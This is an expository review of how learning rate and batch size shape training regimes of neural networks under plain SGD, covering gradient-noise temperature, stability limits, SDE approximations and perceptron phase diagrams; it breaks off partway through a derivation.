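# Training regimes of deep networks under plain SGD: the effects of learning rate and batch size, and how regimes are identified

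## Learning rate, batch size and the meaning of a training regime

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs agree with a set of examples, and the basic method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD draws a few examples at random, computes which small change in the weights would reduce the error on them fastest, and makes that change. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far the weights move at each step, and the batch size, $B$, sets how many examples are used. Depending on these two numbers, the error of the same network on the same data may fall steadily, stop falling, fluctuate sharply or grow without limit. Researchers call these different kinds of behaviour training regimes.

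### The update rule

Suppose the training set holds $P$ examples and $w$ stands for all the weights together. The loss on example $i$, written $\ell_i(w)$, is a number near zero when the prediction is right and confident, and it grows as the prediction gets worse. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class: about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The training loss $L(w)$ is the average of $\ell_i(w)$ over all $P$ examples. One step of SGD is

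$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_t}\nabla \ell_i(w_t),$$

where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the mini-batch, the $B$ examples that the program draws for step $t$. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It points uphill, hence the minus sign. Vanilla SGD is this rule and nothing more, normally with a constant $\eta$. (Common variants add momentum, a running sum of past gradients, or give each weight its own step size.) Setting $B=P$ removes the randomness and leaves full-batch gradient descent.

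An epoch is one pass through the training set, which takes $P/B$ steps. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes about 391 steps at $B=128$ and about 12 at $B=4{,}096$.

Training a classifier reduces its loss, a differentiable substitute for what people want, which is correct answers. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses "error" only for the quantity of interest, such as the fraction of wrong labels, and "loss" for the substitute. Accuracy is one minus the fraction of wrong labels. In a two-class problem, a network that gives the right class a probability of 0.51 has the same accuracy as one that gives it 0.99, but its loss is about 67 times larger. Training accuracy is the fraction of the $P$ training examples that the network classifies correctly,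 and test accuracy is the same fraction for examples it never trained on.

Most of the networks discussed here are overparameterised, meaning that they can fit their whole training set. More formally, *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) calls a problem overparameterised when the number of weights $D$ exceeds $qP$, the number of outputs per example times the number of examples. For CIFAR-10, $qP$ is 500,000, and a network with a few million weights far exceeds it. Exceeding this threshold doesn't prove that a particular network can reach a perfect fit, so the practical check is to train it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a 2017 test in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones, and standard networks still fitted them almost perfectly.

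When an overparameterised network can fit its training data perfectly, the weights that do so typically form a surface of dimension $D-qP$ in weight space. These solutions all have the same training loss, but some do well on test data and others badly. The learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$ may therefore affect which solution a run reaches, as well as how fast it gets there.

### Gradient noise and temperature

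The mini-batch gradient is an estimate of the gradient of the full training loss. Its average over all possible mini-batches equals the full gradient, but any single mini-batch over-represents some examples and leaves out most of the others, so the estimate has a random error. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the individual examples' gradients, which measures how much those gradients differ from one another. If SGD draws $B$ examples independently, the sum of their gradients has covariance $B\Sigma$. Dividing the sum by $B$ divides its covariance by $B^2$, which leaves $\Sigma/B$. The typical size of the error is the square root of the variance, so quadrupling the batch size only halves it.

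Real training code usually shuffles the data and works through it without repeats. In that case, according to *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023), the factor $1/B$ becomes

$$\frac{P-B}{B(P-1)}.$$

For $P=50{,}000$ and $B=500$ the two factors differ by one per cent. They differ substantially only when the batch is a sizeable share of the training set, and at $B=P$ the second factor is zero, as it should be.

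Neither factor accounts for $\Sigma$, which changes as the weights move. At weights where the network fits every example with zero loss, every example's gradient is zero, so the noise disappears whatever the batch size.

The learning rate multiplies the noise along with the signal. Take $n$ steps, few enough that the gradient hardly changes along the way. The systematic part of the motion adds up to $-\eta n\nabla L$. The random parts have variance $\eta^2\Sigma/B$ each, and together

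$$n\,\eta^2\,\frac{\Sigma}{B} = (\eta n)\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,\Sigma.$$

Two runs with the same $\eta n$ have therefore drifted equally far, and their accumulated noise differs only through $\eta/B$. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call this ratio the temperature, $T=\eta/B$. A run with $\eta=0.1$ and $B=128$ has the same temperature as one with $\eta=0.4$ and $B=512$. Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, caution that $T$ isn't a thermodynamic quantity, since training generally doesn't reach thermal equilibrium. The argument also fails when a single step changes the gradient a lot, because the sums above are then wrong and $\eta$ matters in its own right.

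Some older papers instead use a "noise scale", $\eta(P/B-1)$, for example *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017). For batches much smaller than the training set, this is approximately $P$ times the temperature, so it orders runs on one dataset the same way. Its values aren't comparable between datasets of different sizes.

### Sharpness and the shapes of loss curves

The largest stable learning rate depends on how strongly the loss surface curves. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is called the sharpness. A learning rate that works well along low-curvature directions can overshoot along the sharpest one. On a quadratic loss, full-batch gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is stable only while $\lambda_{\max}$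 is below $2/\eta$.

Sharpness depends on the current weights, the data and the architecture, so a learning rate that is modest for one network can be very large for a nearly identical one. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), changing one stride setting (how far a filter moves between positions) in the last block of an image classifier raised the sharpness at the start of training from 32 to 1,052.

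Experimenters usually monitor a run by its loss curve, which plots the loss against the number of steps. In the easy case the loss drops steeply, then ever more slowly, and never rises by much. In another common case it drops and then fluctuates within a band without making progress. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that SGD with a sufficiently small fixed learning rate settles into a neighbourhood of a minimum but does not converge to the minimum itself. In a third case the loss spikes. Within a few steps it climbs far above its recent level, sometimes above its starting value, then comes back down as training continues. In a diverging run the loss never recovers, and either grows until the numbers overflow or gets stuck near the value for uniform guessing, which for ten classes is $\ln 10\approx 2.3$.

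It helps to know which loss a plot shows. Many training programs record the loss on the current mini-batch, which would fluctuate even if the weights were fixed, because each point is computed on different examples. The full training loss doesn't have this noise but takes more computation to measure.

The shape of a loss curve doesn't settle its cause. In *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability*, Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) point out that the loss can rise under SGD for two unrelated reasons. An unlucky mini-batch can push the weights the wrong way, even at a small learning rate, or the step can be too long for the local curvature, so that the weights overshoot and oscillate. Bad examples in the data can also make the loss oscillate. A Google student exercise on an oscillating loss curve accepts both removing such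 examples and lowering the learning rate as remedies.

### Two uses of "regime"

A regime is a range of settings, or a stretch of training, in which one stated rule describes the behaviour and outside which the rule fails. One such rule is that the outcome depends on $\eta$ and $B$ only through their ratio. The rule makes the regime's boundary testable, because one can change $\eta$ and $B$ while keeping their ratio fixed and check whether the outcome changes. Similar-looking curves alone are a weaker basis for grouping runs into a regime.

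A regime can mean a region in the plane of batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$. Each point is a complete training run, coloured by some measurement of the result. Sclocchi and Wyart draw maps of this kind with three regions and call them phase diagrams, a term from physics. On logarithmic axes, with $B$ horizontal, all runs at the same temperature lie on a diagonal of slope one. A limit on temperature therefore appears as a diagonal boundary, a limit on batch size as a vertical one, and a cap on the learning rate as a horizontal one.

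In the other use, a regime is a stage within a single run, such as early or late training. The behaviour can change even when the settings stay fixed, because the weights move to places with different sharpness and gradient noise. For example, Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD with Large Learning Rates*, trained a linear classifier on 100 synthetic points in two classes for 6,400 steps, with a batch size of 80 and constant learning rates from 3.2 to 25.6, far above the usual range. The loss jumped and oscillated at first, then fell steadily.

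They plotted the full training loss averaged over 50 runs with different random mini-batches, so the early instability is unlikely to come from one unlucky draw. In their theory, the stable stage begins once the loss falls below a threshold. Below it, the next step lowers the loss on average over the possible mini-batches. At large learning rates the threshold shrinks in proportion to $1/\eta$. The proofs cover linear and two-layer classifiers on linearly separable data, so for deep networks the boundary has to be measured.

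"Regime" can describe a phase of training or a whole run, and the two uses are easily confused, partly because papers in this literature often label a whole run by its initial phase. Smith and colleagues do this, although they note that with a carefully tuned learning-rate schedule a run might be curvature-dominated early on, with the sharpness limiting the step, and noise-dominated late. Their reason is that with the simple schedules practitioners prefer, the initial phase generally determines the best learning rate.

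### Compute budgets

Comparing two settings also requires deciding when to stop training. Smith and colleagues list three usual choices. A constant epoch budget gives every run the same number of passes through the data, while a constant step budget fixes the number of weight updates. An unlimited budget lets each run continue until its test accuracy peaks or reaches a preset target.

On CIFAR-10, 200 epochs amount to 78,125 steps at $B=128$ but only about 2,441 at $B=4{,}096$. If the budget is instead 10,000 steps, the small-batch run sees the data about 26 times and the large-batch run 819 times. As Shallue and colleagues explain, an epoch budget lets small batches take more steps, while a step budget lets large batches process more data. Changing the budget can therefore easily reverse the ranking of the two settings, even though neither run behaves differently. An epoch budget is fair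 when total computation is the main constraint, and a step budget is fair when waiting time is, provided that enough processors work in parallel for a large batch to take no longer than a small one.

The effect of temperature also depends on whether the training budget is fixed in epochs or steps. A run of $E$ epochs takes $EP/B$ steps, so its total drift $\eta n$ equals $T\,E\,P$. At a fixed number of epochs, two runs at the same temperature therefore cover the same $\eta n$, and the small-step argument predicts the same result for both. It does not predict this at a fixed number of steps. For example, $\eta=0.1$ at $B=128$ and $\eta=3.2$ at $B=4{,}096$ give the same temperature, but after 10,000 steps the second run has covered 32 times the $\eta n$ of the first, provided training remains stable at that learning rate. Claims that only the ratio $\eta/B$ matters therefore assume a fixed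 number of epochs, even when a paper doesn't state this.

Training to a target error avoids choosing a stopping time but requires choosing the target. That choice matters because noisy error curves cross. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* plots two runs of one image classifier that finish with validation errors (errors on held-out images) of 24.0 and 24.4 per cent. The lead changes several times during training, even when each curve shows only the best error so far, so a different run may reach a laxer target first.

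Researchers identify regimes in several ways. Some solve simple models exactly and then check the predictions on deep networks. Others train networks over a grid of settings, either retuning the learning rate at each batch size or holding it fixed and sorting the runs by loss and accuracy. Some measure sharpness during training to detect changes that may not appear in the loss curve, and some alter or copy a run midway to test whether a stage differs from the one before it. The newest approach automates the sorting with algorithms that compare weights or whole trajectories.

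## Theory: noise and curvature on a quadratic loss

Most smooth losses are approximately quadratic near a minimum, and SGD on a quadratic is simple enough to solve exactly. The simplest case is a network with a single weight $w$ and the loss $L(w)=\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, which has its minimum at zero, gradient $\lambda w$, and curvature $\lambda$ everywhere. Even in this crude model, batch size affects SGD in two separate ways, because a mini-batch can give the wrong gradient and the wrong curvature.

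### The limit 2/λ

With the full-batch gradient, one step is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\lambda w_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t .$$

The weight shrinks towards zero only if the multiplier $1-\eta\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which means $0<\eta<2/\lambda$. For $\lambda=10$ the limit is 0.2. Below $\eta=0.1$ the weight approaches the minimum from one side. Between 0.1 and 0.2 the multiplier is negative, so the weight jumps across the minimum at every step and lands closer to it. At exactly 0.2 it jumps between $w$ and $-w$ indefinitely, and at 0.21 each jump is 10 per cent longer than the last.

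With many weights, the same calculation holds separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. As the learning rate rises, the sharpest direction becomes unstable first, so the whole system is stable only if $\eta<2/\lambda_{\max}$. This limit can make progress along flatter directions very slow. If the sharpest curvature is 10 and the flattest is 0.01, the learning rate must stay below 0.2, and a rate of 0.19 removes only 0.19 per cent of the error along the flattest direction at each step.

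### Additive gradient noise

Suppose the mini-batch gradient is $\lambda w$ plus a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/B$, which doesn't depend on $w$. Let $V_t$ be the variance of the weight after $t$ steps, over many runs with different random mini-batches. Each step multiplies the old variance by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ and adds the new noise:

$$V_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)^2V_t+\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}.$$

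The variance stops changing when the two effects balance, which happens at

$$V=\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2/B}{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^2}=\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{B\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)} .$$

A proposition in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives this formula for noise of any fixed variance, with the condition $0<\eta\lambda<2$. When $\eta\lambda$ is small, the bracket is close to 2 and $V\approx T\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, where $T=\eta/B$ is the temperature. In that limit $\eta$ and $B$ matter only through their ratio. Here are three settings with the same temperature, $T=0.001$, for $\lambda=10$ and $\sigma^2=1$:

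| $\eta$ | $B$ | $\eta\lambda$ | Stationary variance | Small-step value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | about $5.3\times10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | $1\times10^{-4}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.2 | 200 | 2 | none | $5\times10^{-5}$ |

At $\eta=0.1$ the multiplier is zero, so each step replaces the old weight with fresh noise. At $\eta=0.2$ each step adds $2\times10^{-4}$ to the variance and none of it decays, so the variance grows linearly with the number of steps.

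At a fixed temperature $T$, the learning rate is $TB$, which reaches $2/\lambda$ at $B=2/(\lambda T)$, here 200. Past that batch size, the learning rate can't keep growing with $B$. Smith and colleagues use this limit to explain the change from the noise-dominated to the curvature-dominated regime. Researchers test this explanation on real networks by sweeping the batch size and retuning the learning rate at each value.

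The small-step approximation becomes inaccurate well before the learning rate reaches the stability limit. The exact variance is larger by a factor of $2/(2-\eta\lambda)$, which is 20 at $\eta=0.19$ and $\lambda=10$. In *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) derived the stationary distribution for discrete steps in many dimensions and found that the fluctuations are far larger than continuous-time theory predicts and have a different shape. The shape differs because the correction factor grows with $\lambda$, which stretches the distribution of weights most along the sharpest directions.

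The variance also takes much longer to become stationary in some directions than in others. At $\eta=0.01$, a variance that starts at zero comes within 1 per cent of its final value after 22 steps if $\lambda=10$, but after about 23,000 steps if $\lambda=0.01$.

### Curvature that differs between examples

Now remove the additive noise and let each example have its own parabola, $\ell_i(w)=\tfrac12a_iw^2$. All of these parabolas have their minimum at zero, but their curvatures $a_i$ differ, with mean $\lambda$ and variance $s^2$. A mini-batch of $B$ independent draws has an average curvature with mean $\lambda$ and variance $s^2/B$. One step multiplies $w$ by one minus $\eta$ times that average, so the mean of $w^2$ changes by the factor

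$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\frac{\eta^2s^2}{B}.$$

If this factor is below one, the mean square shrinks to zero. If it is above one, the mean square grows exponentially. Mean-square stability therefore requires

$$\eta<\frac{2\lambda}{\lambda^2+s^2/B}.$$

Suppose one training example in ten has curvature 100 and the rest have curvature 0. Then $\lambda=10$ and $s^2=900$. The limit on $\eta$ is 0.02 at $B=1$, 0.1 at $B=9$, and about 0.198 at $B=900$, close to the full-batch limit of 0.2. The limit at $B=1$ equals $2/100$, the limit for the sharp examples alone, because the flat examples never move the weight.

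For small batches, $s^2/B$ is larger than $\lambda^2$, and the condition becomes approximately $\eta/B<2\lambda/s^2$, which caps the temperature. For large batches, it becomes $\eta<2/\lambda$, which caps the learning rate. The transition is around $B=s^2/\lambda^2$, which is 9 in the example. This is one of several quantities that could be called the "critical batch size", and it concerns only stability. On a map of batch size against learning rate, the boundary rises diagonally and then flattens.

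When an overparameterised network fits every example, the additive noise is zero at the minimum, so only this effect of curvature remains. The examples still differ in curvature, which produces noise proportional to the distance from the minimum. On the parabola, SGD therefore either converges to the minimum or diverges, rather than fluctuating around it at a steady level.

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, built a one-dimensional loss that shows this. It is the average of two functions and has two global minima, at 0 and 1, with the same average curvature of 2. At 0 both functions have curvature 2. At 1 their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, so $s=1.8$ and the learning rate limit for $B=1$ is about 0.55. With a learning rate of 0.7, gradient descent that starts near 1 converges to 1, because the learning rate is below its limit of 1.0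 there. SGD that starts $10^{-5}$ away from 1 converges to 0.

They then tested the idea on small networks with 1,000 training images, because $s$, which they call non-uniformity, takes a lot of computation. They used squared error because the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss vanishes at its minima, so a quadratic approximates that loss poorly there. For batches much smaller than the training set, their condition requires roughly $s\le\sqrt B/\eta$.

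In one test, Wu and colleagues added 200 randomly labelled images to the training set, trained with gradient descent at $\eta=0.1$, and reached a solution with non-uniformity $s=51.7$. At the same learning rate, the ceiling on $s$ for SGD is 100 with $B=100$ and 20 with $B=4$. As predicted, SGD stayed at the solution with $B=100$ and left it with $B=4$. It left within a small number of steps, whereas a random walk over a barrier takes exponentially long, so instability is the better explanation. With very small batches, SGD's solutions had much lower non-uniformity than the ceiling allows. The theory doesn't explain why SGD's solutions also had lower sharpness. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a strong correlation between sharpness and non-uniformity, which they observed but did not derive.

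In many dimensions their condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Mulayoff and Michaeli found the exact threshold in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023). They proved that reducing the batch size can lower this threshold but never raise it, and that SGD has the same threshold as a simpler algorithm that takes a single-example step with probability roughly $1/B$ and a full-batch step otherwise. This equivalence is easy to verify in one dimension, because a single-example step adds $\eta^2s^2$ to the factor above, and taking it a fraction $1/B$ of the time adds $\eta^2s^2/B$.

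Mean-square stability is a strict standard because a few extreme runs can dominate an average. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two losses of curvature 1 and 3, $\eta=1$ and $B=1$. Each step multiplies the weight by either 0 or $-2$, with equal probability. The mean of $w^2$ doubles at every step, yet every run eventually hits zero and stays there. Lyapunov stability is a weaker standard that requires the average logarithm of the weight's size to stay bounded, so it describes the typical run.

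One experiment tested the shape of the stability boundary on a language model with 150 million weights. The model was trained with Adam, which gives each weight its own step size, so the results are only indirect evidence about plain SGD. At several points in training, the step sizes were frozen, the loss was replaced with a local quadratic, and runs continued with $\eta$ and $B$ multiplied by factors from ¼ to 4. As mean-square theory predicts, the divergent runs lay beyond a diagonal line in the plane of $\eta$ and $B$ for models trained with batch sizes of 1 and 64, and above a fixed $\eta$ for models trained with a batch size of 1,024. In some cases, a run stayed stable but another with half the learning rate and half the batch size diverged. Mean-square theory rules this out, so typical-run stability probably determined which runs diverged in those cases.

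### The stochastic differential equation

Many theoretical papers on SGD replace the discrete steps with a continuous equation,

$$dw=-\nabla L(w)\,dt+\sqrt{T}\,\Sigma(w)^{1/2}\,dW_t ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the examples' gradients, as before, and $W_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments over a time $h$ are Gaussian with variance $h$. One SGD step corresponds to a time of $\eta$. Moving the equation forward by that amount gives a drift of $-\eta\nabla L$ and noise of variance $T\eta\Sigma=\eta^2\Sigma/B$, which are the mean and variance of an SGD step. The equation contains $\eta$ and $B$ only through $T$, so it implies the temperature rule, that only $\eta/B$ matters at a fixed number of epochs.

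Smith and colleagues state that the derivation assumes the examples' gradients behave like independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails. The batch must be much larger than one, so that the central limit theorem makes the error Gaussian, and much smaller than the training set. The learning rate must be far below $2/\lambda_{\max}$. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the mini-batch, breaks the independence, so they compute the statistics over a fixed number of examples whatever the batch size. They also derive the temperature rule without assuming Gaussian noise or large batches.

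The restriction on the learning rate matters most. On the parabola, the equation gives a stationary variance of $T\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$ at any learning rate, even at $\eta=0.2$, where SGD has no stationary state.

Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) objected in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* that the existing proof of the SDE approximation covers only learning rates below some tiny, unspecified constant. Testing the approximation directly seemed computationally infeasible, because an accurate simulation of the SDE needs the full gradient and the noise covariance at many small time steps.

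Their way round this was to modify SGD so that it approaches the equation gradually. Pick a whole number $l$ and divide the learning rate by $l$. At each step, draw two independent mini-batches and combine their gradients with the weights

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1-\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}.$$

These weights sum to 1, so the mean gradient is unchanged, and their squares sum to $l$, so the noise variance is $l$ times larger. Over $l$ steps, the drift and noise match those of one ordinary SGD step. At $l=1$ the method is plain SGD. Li and colleagues proved that as $l$ grows, the method converges to the differential equation at a fixed, finite learning rate, with an error of order $1/l$. If raising $l$ doesn't change the training curve, the equation describes SGD well in that setting.

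The test used CIFAR-10, a 32-layer residual network and values of $l$ up to 32. With $B=128$ and $\eta=0.8$, the curves matched SGD's. With $B=1{,}024$ and $\eta=6.4$, which give the same temperature, they converged to a different curve from SGD's. A separate experiment suggests that the shape of the noise doesn't explain the difference. Full-batch gradient descent with added Gaussian noise of matching covariance reached 89.3 per cent test accuracy, against 89.4 for SGD and 75.5 for gradient descent without noise.

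Li and colleagues also showed how to predict the failure from one small-batch run. Let $G$ be the squared length of the full gradient once training has settled, and $N$ the total variance of the mini-batch gradient. They proved that if $\eta$ and $B$ both grow by a factor $k$, the settled state must change appreciably once $k$ exceeds about $2(1+N/G)$. On three networks, this threshold was close to the $k$ at which test error began to rise. The proof covers networks trained with weight decay (a small shrinkage of the weights at every step) whose normalisation layers make the output independent of the overall size of the weights.

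The parabola gives some intuition for why $N/G$ matters. Its stationary variance implies $G/N=\eta\lambda/(2-\eta\lambda)$, which is about 0.05 at $\eta=0.01$ and 1 at $\eta=0.1$. A full gradient that is large compared with the noise therefore suggests that the steps are long for the curvature. Li and colleagues constructed a case where the temperature rule holds at all learning rates but the stochastic differential equation fails, so equal results at equal temperature don't prove that the equation is right.

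### Signal and noise with many curvatures

Real Hessians have eigenvalues of very different sizes, which often follow a power law. *A View of Mini-batch SGD via Generating Functions* (Velikanov, Kuznedelev and Yarotsky, 2022) solves this case for models that are linear in their weights and trained with squared loss on a target they can fit. It assumes that the Hessian's eigenvalues, ordered from largest to smallest, satisfy $\lambda_k\propto k^{-\nu}$, and that the part of the initial loss in direction $k$ and all flatter ones is proportional to $k^{-\rho}$. Under these assumptions, either of two sources can dominate the loss late in training.

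One source of the remaining loss is the part of the target that the model hasn't learned yet. After $t$ steps, gradient descent has mostly removed the error along directions whose curvature exceeds about $1/(\eta t)$, roughly the first $(\eta t)^{1/\nu}$ of them. The loss left in the flatter directions falls as $t^{-\rho/\nu}$. The other source is sampling noise from earlier steps. The noise variance is proportional to the current loss, so the noise is strongest early on, and it pushes the weights along every direction, including flat ones where the error decays very slowly. The loss left by that early noise falls as $t^{-(2-1/\nu)}$.

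Whichever falls more slowly determines the late loss. If $\rho/\nu<2-1/\nu$, training is in what Velikanov and colleagues call the signal-dominated phase, and otherwise it is in the noise-dominated phase. This noise-dominated phase differs from the noise-dominated regime, in which only $\eta/B$ matters. The exponents $\nu$ and $\rho$ come from the data and the model. Training is signal-dominated on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On MNIST, the fitted exponents predict a loss falling as $t^{-0.25}$, which agrees with the measured curves. Momentum always helps in the signal-dominated phase, whereas a negative momentum coefficient can be better in the noise-dominated phase.

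The loss can follow the signal term first and the noise term later if the noise term starts much smaller but falls more slowly. Take $\nu=1.5$ and $\rho=3$, so the signal term falls as $t^{-2}$ and the noise term as $t^{-4/3}$. If the signal term starts 100 times larger, the two are equal after 1,000 steps, since $100\times1000^{-2}=1000^{-4/3}$. Quadrupling the batch size at the same learning rate makes the noise term about four times smaller and delays the crossing by a factor of about eight. Velikanov and colleagues saw such crossings in simulated data, and they note that with little noise and a small learning rate, a realistic run may end before reaching one.

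Their stability condition also extends the temperature cap to many directions. For batches much smaller than the training set, convergence requires $\eta/B<2/\lambda_{\mathrm{crit}}$, where $\lambda_{\mathrm{crit}}$ depends on all the eigenvalues and is at most their sum. Many eigenvalues, each too small to destabilise gradient descent, can therefore limit the temperature together. If $\nu$ is between ½ and 1, the sum is infinite in the idealised model and the loss eventually diverges at any constant learning rate, although it may fall for a long time first. These results assume, as an approximation, that the noise depends on the data only through the spectrum. The approximation is exact for some symmetric datasets, and in their experiments it predicts losses on MNIST and CIFAR-10 well.

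### Moment equations for finite steps

For steps that aren't small, the differential equation now has a more accurate successor, though only for small networks. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, follow the mean and covariance of the weights over many runs from the same starting point, and derive their equations from the discrete update. The parabola shows what they gain. A full-batch step multiplies the variance by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$, so the change per unit of time is

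$$\frac{(1-\eta\lambda)^2-1}{\eta}\,V=(-2\lambda+\eta\lambda^2)\,V .$$

The standard differential equation has only the $-2\lambda$ term, which always shrinks the variance. Schmid and Murray also keep the $\eta\lambda^2$ term, and the two cancel at $\eta=2/\lambda$. More elaborate differential equations add corrections as a series in $\eta\lambda$, but the series converges only when $\eta\lambda<1$, so they can't describe the instability at $\eta\lambda=2$ either.

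With mini-batches, their equations give a limit on curvature of

$$\frac{2}{\eta\left(1+s^2/(B\lambda^2)\right)}$$

along a single direction, which is the mean-square condition derived above, minus a small correction. The correction comes from a link between gradient noise and changes in curvature. It is zero where the network fits every example, and in the network they tested it changed the limit by less than 1 per cent. Typical runs can stay bounded somewhat beyond this limit, and where between the two thresholds real trajectories settle remains open. Late-training measurements approach the same problem through batch sharpness, the expected curvature of a mini-batch's own loss along its gradient.

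In 800 runs of a linear network with eight weights, the loss curves predicted by the equations matched SGD much better than gradient flow (the limit of infinitely small steps) did when the learning rate was large or the batch small. On a nonlinear network that separates handwritten zeros from ones, the predicted total variance was within 10 per cent of the measured value at low and intermediate noise, but the predictions failed at higher noise. The method tracks only means and covariances, as if the weights had a Gaussian distribution, and with small batches the distribution develops heavy tails. The covariance matrix also has a row and a column for every weight, which limited the tests to networks with a few thousand weights.

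### Curvature that changes during training

A parabola has the same curvature $\lambda$ everywhere, so the weight diverges whenever the learning rate exceeds $2/\lambda$. A deep network may instead move to a flatter region and continue training. Constant curvature also rules out progressive sharpening, the steady rise of sharpness while training is still stable.

Schmid and Murray's equations can describe some of this because they include how curvature varies with the weights. In them, the average weight moves downhill on the loss plus a penalty, which in one dimension is half the variance times the curvature. A wider spread of runs therefore pushes the average towards flatter regions. In full-batch training, sharpness rises until it passes $2/\eta$. The variance along the sharpest direction then begins to grow and pushes the sharpness back down. The equations have an equilibrium with sharpness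 at $2/\eta$, the edge of stability. For a single run, the variance at that equilibrium corresponds to the squared size of its oscillation across the valley.

The effect of changing curvature depends on the stage of training. Meterez and colleagues saved their language model after every tenth of training and continued from each copy on a fixed quadratic loss. They measured how long the predicted fall in loss stayed within 10 per cent of the true one. At a batch size of 64, it did so for at most 0.3 per cent of the training budget from any copy in the first 60 per cent of training, but for 8.4 per cent from the copy at 90 per cent. Those runs used a decaying learning rate. With a constant learning rate, the case closest to vanilla SGD, the quadratic followed the true loss very poorly. Meterez and colleagues suspect that edge-of-stability behaviour is responsible but did not test this.

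## Theory: phase diagrams of simple classifiers and their test on deep networks

The quadratic models describe weights close to a minimum and barely depend on the training set size, $P$. In classification, $P$ matters because a larger training set contains examples closer to the border between the classes, which are the hardest to fit. Sclocchi and Wyart worked out the consequences for $\eta$ and $B$ in the perceptron, a very simple classifier, and then looked for the same pattern in deep networks.

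### The perceptron and its data

A perceptron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and its prediction is the sign of that sum. Here each example is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is large and the number of training examples, $P$, is much larger. The label is $y=1$ if the first number, $x_1$, is positive and $y=-1$ if it is negative. The other $d-1$ numbers are Gaussian noise. Physicists call the rule that produces the labels the teacher and the model that learns it the student. The student's output is $f=w\cdot x/\sqrt d$, and its weights start at zero.

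The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\kappa-yf)$, with margin $\kappa>0$. An example's loss is exactly zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least $\kappa$. Training can therefore finish, whereas the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. Sclocchi and Wyart stop each run when every example has zero loss, so they don't have to choose a compute budget.

An exponent $\chi$ sets how many examples lie near the border. The density of $x_1$ is proportional to $|x_1|^{\chi}e^{-x_1^2/2}$, so $\chi=0$ gives an ordinary Gaussian and a larger $\chi$ leaves the border emptier and the problem easier. The chance that an example lies within a small distance $r$ of the border is proportional to $r^{1+\chi}$. Among $P$ examples, the closest one therefore sits at a distance of order $P^{-\gamma}$, with

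$$\gamma=\frac{1}{1+\chi}.$$

### Useful and useless weights

The useful weight is $w_1$, and $w_\perp$ is the norm of the other $d-1$ weights. A large $w_1$ pushes outputs towards the correct label, while the other weights add a random amount to every output. As $w_1/w_\perp$ grows, the student's decision boundary turns towards the teacher's.

At each step, the unfitted examples in the mini-batch push the weights along their own inputs. Along the useful direction every push has the same sign. Along the useless directions the pushes are random and accumulate like a random walk. Let $u$ be the fraction of examples that still have a loss, and count time as $\eta$ multiplied by the number of steps. The noise then makes $w_\perp^2$ grow at the rate $Tu$, so $w_\perp$ itself grows at the rate $Tu/(2w_\perp)$, which gets slower as $w_\perp$ gets longer. The average gradient pulls the other way,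 because the examples left unfitted tend to be the ones that the useless weights push to the wrong side. This pull is of order $u/\sqrt d$ and doesn't depend on $w_\perp$. The push and the pull balance at

$$w_\perp\propto T\sqrt d .$$

Doubling the temperature therefore doubles the useless weights. The fraction $u$ cancels, so the balance point does not move during training, while $w_1$ keeps growing more and more slowly. The calculation uses the stochastic differential equation, so it assumes small steps and batches much smaller than $P$.

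Training ends when $w_1$ is large enough for every example. For an example at distance $|x_1|$ from the border, zero loss requires

$$\frac{w_1}{w_\perp}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{|x_1|}\left(\frac{\kappa\sqrt d}{w_\perp}+c\right),$$

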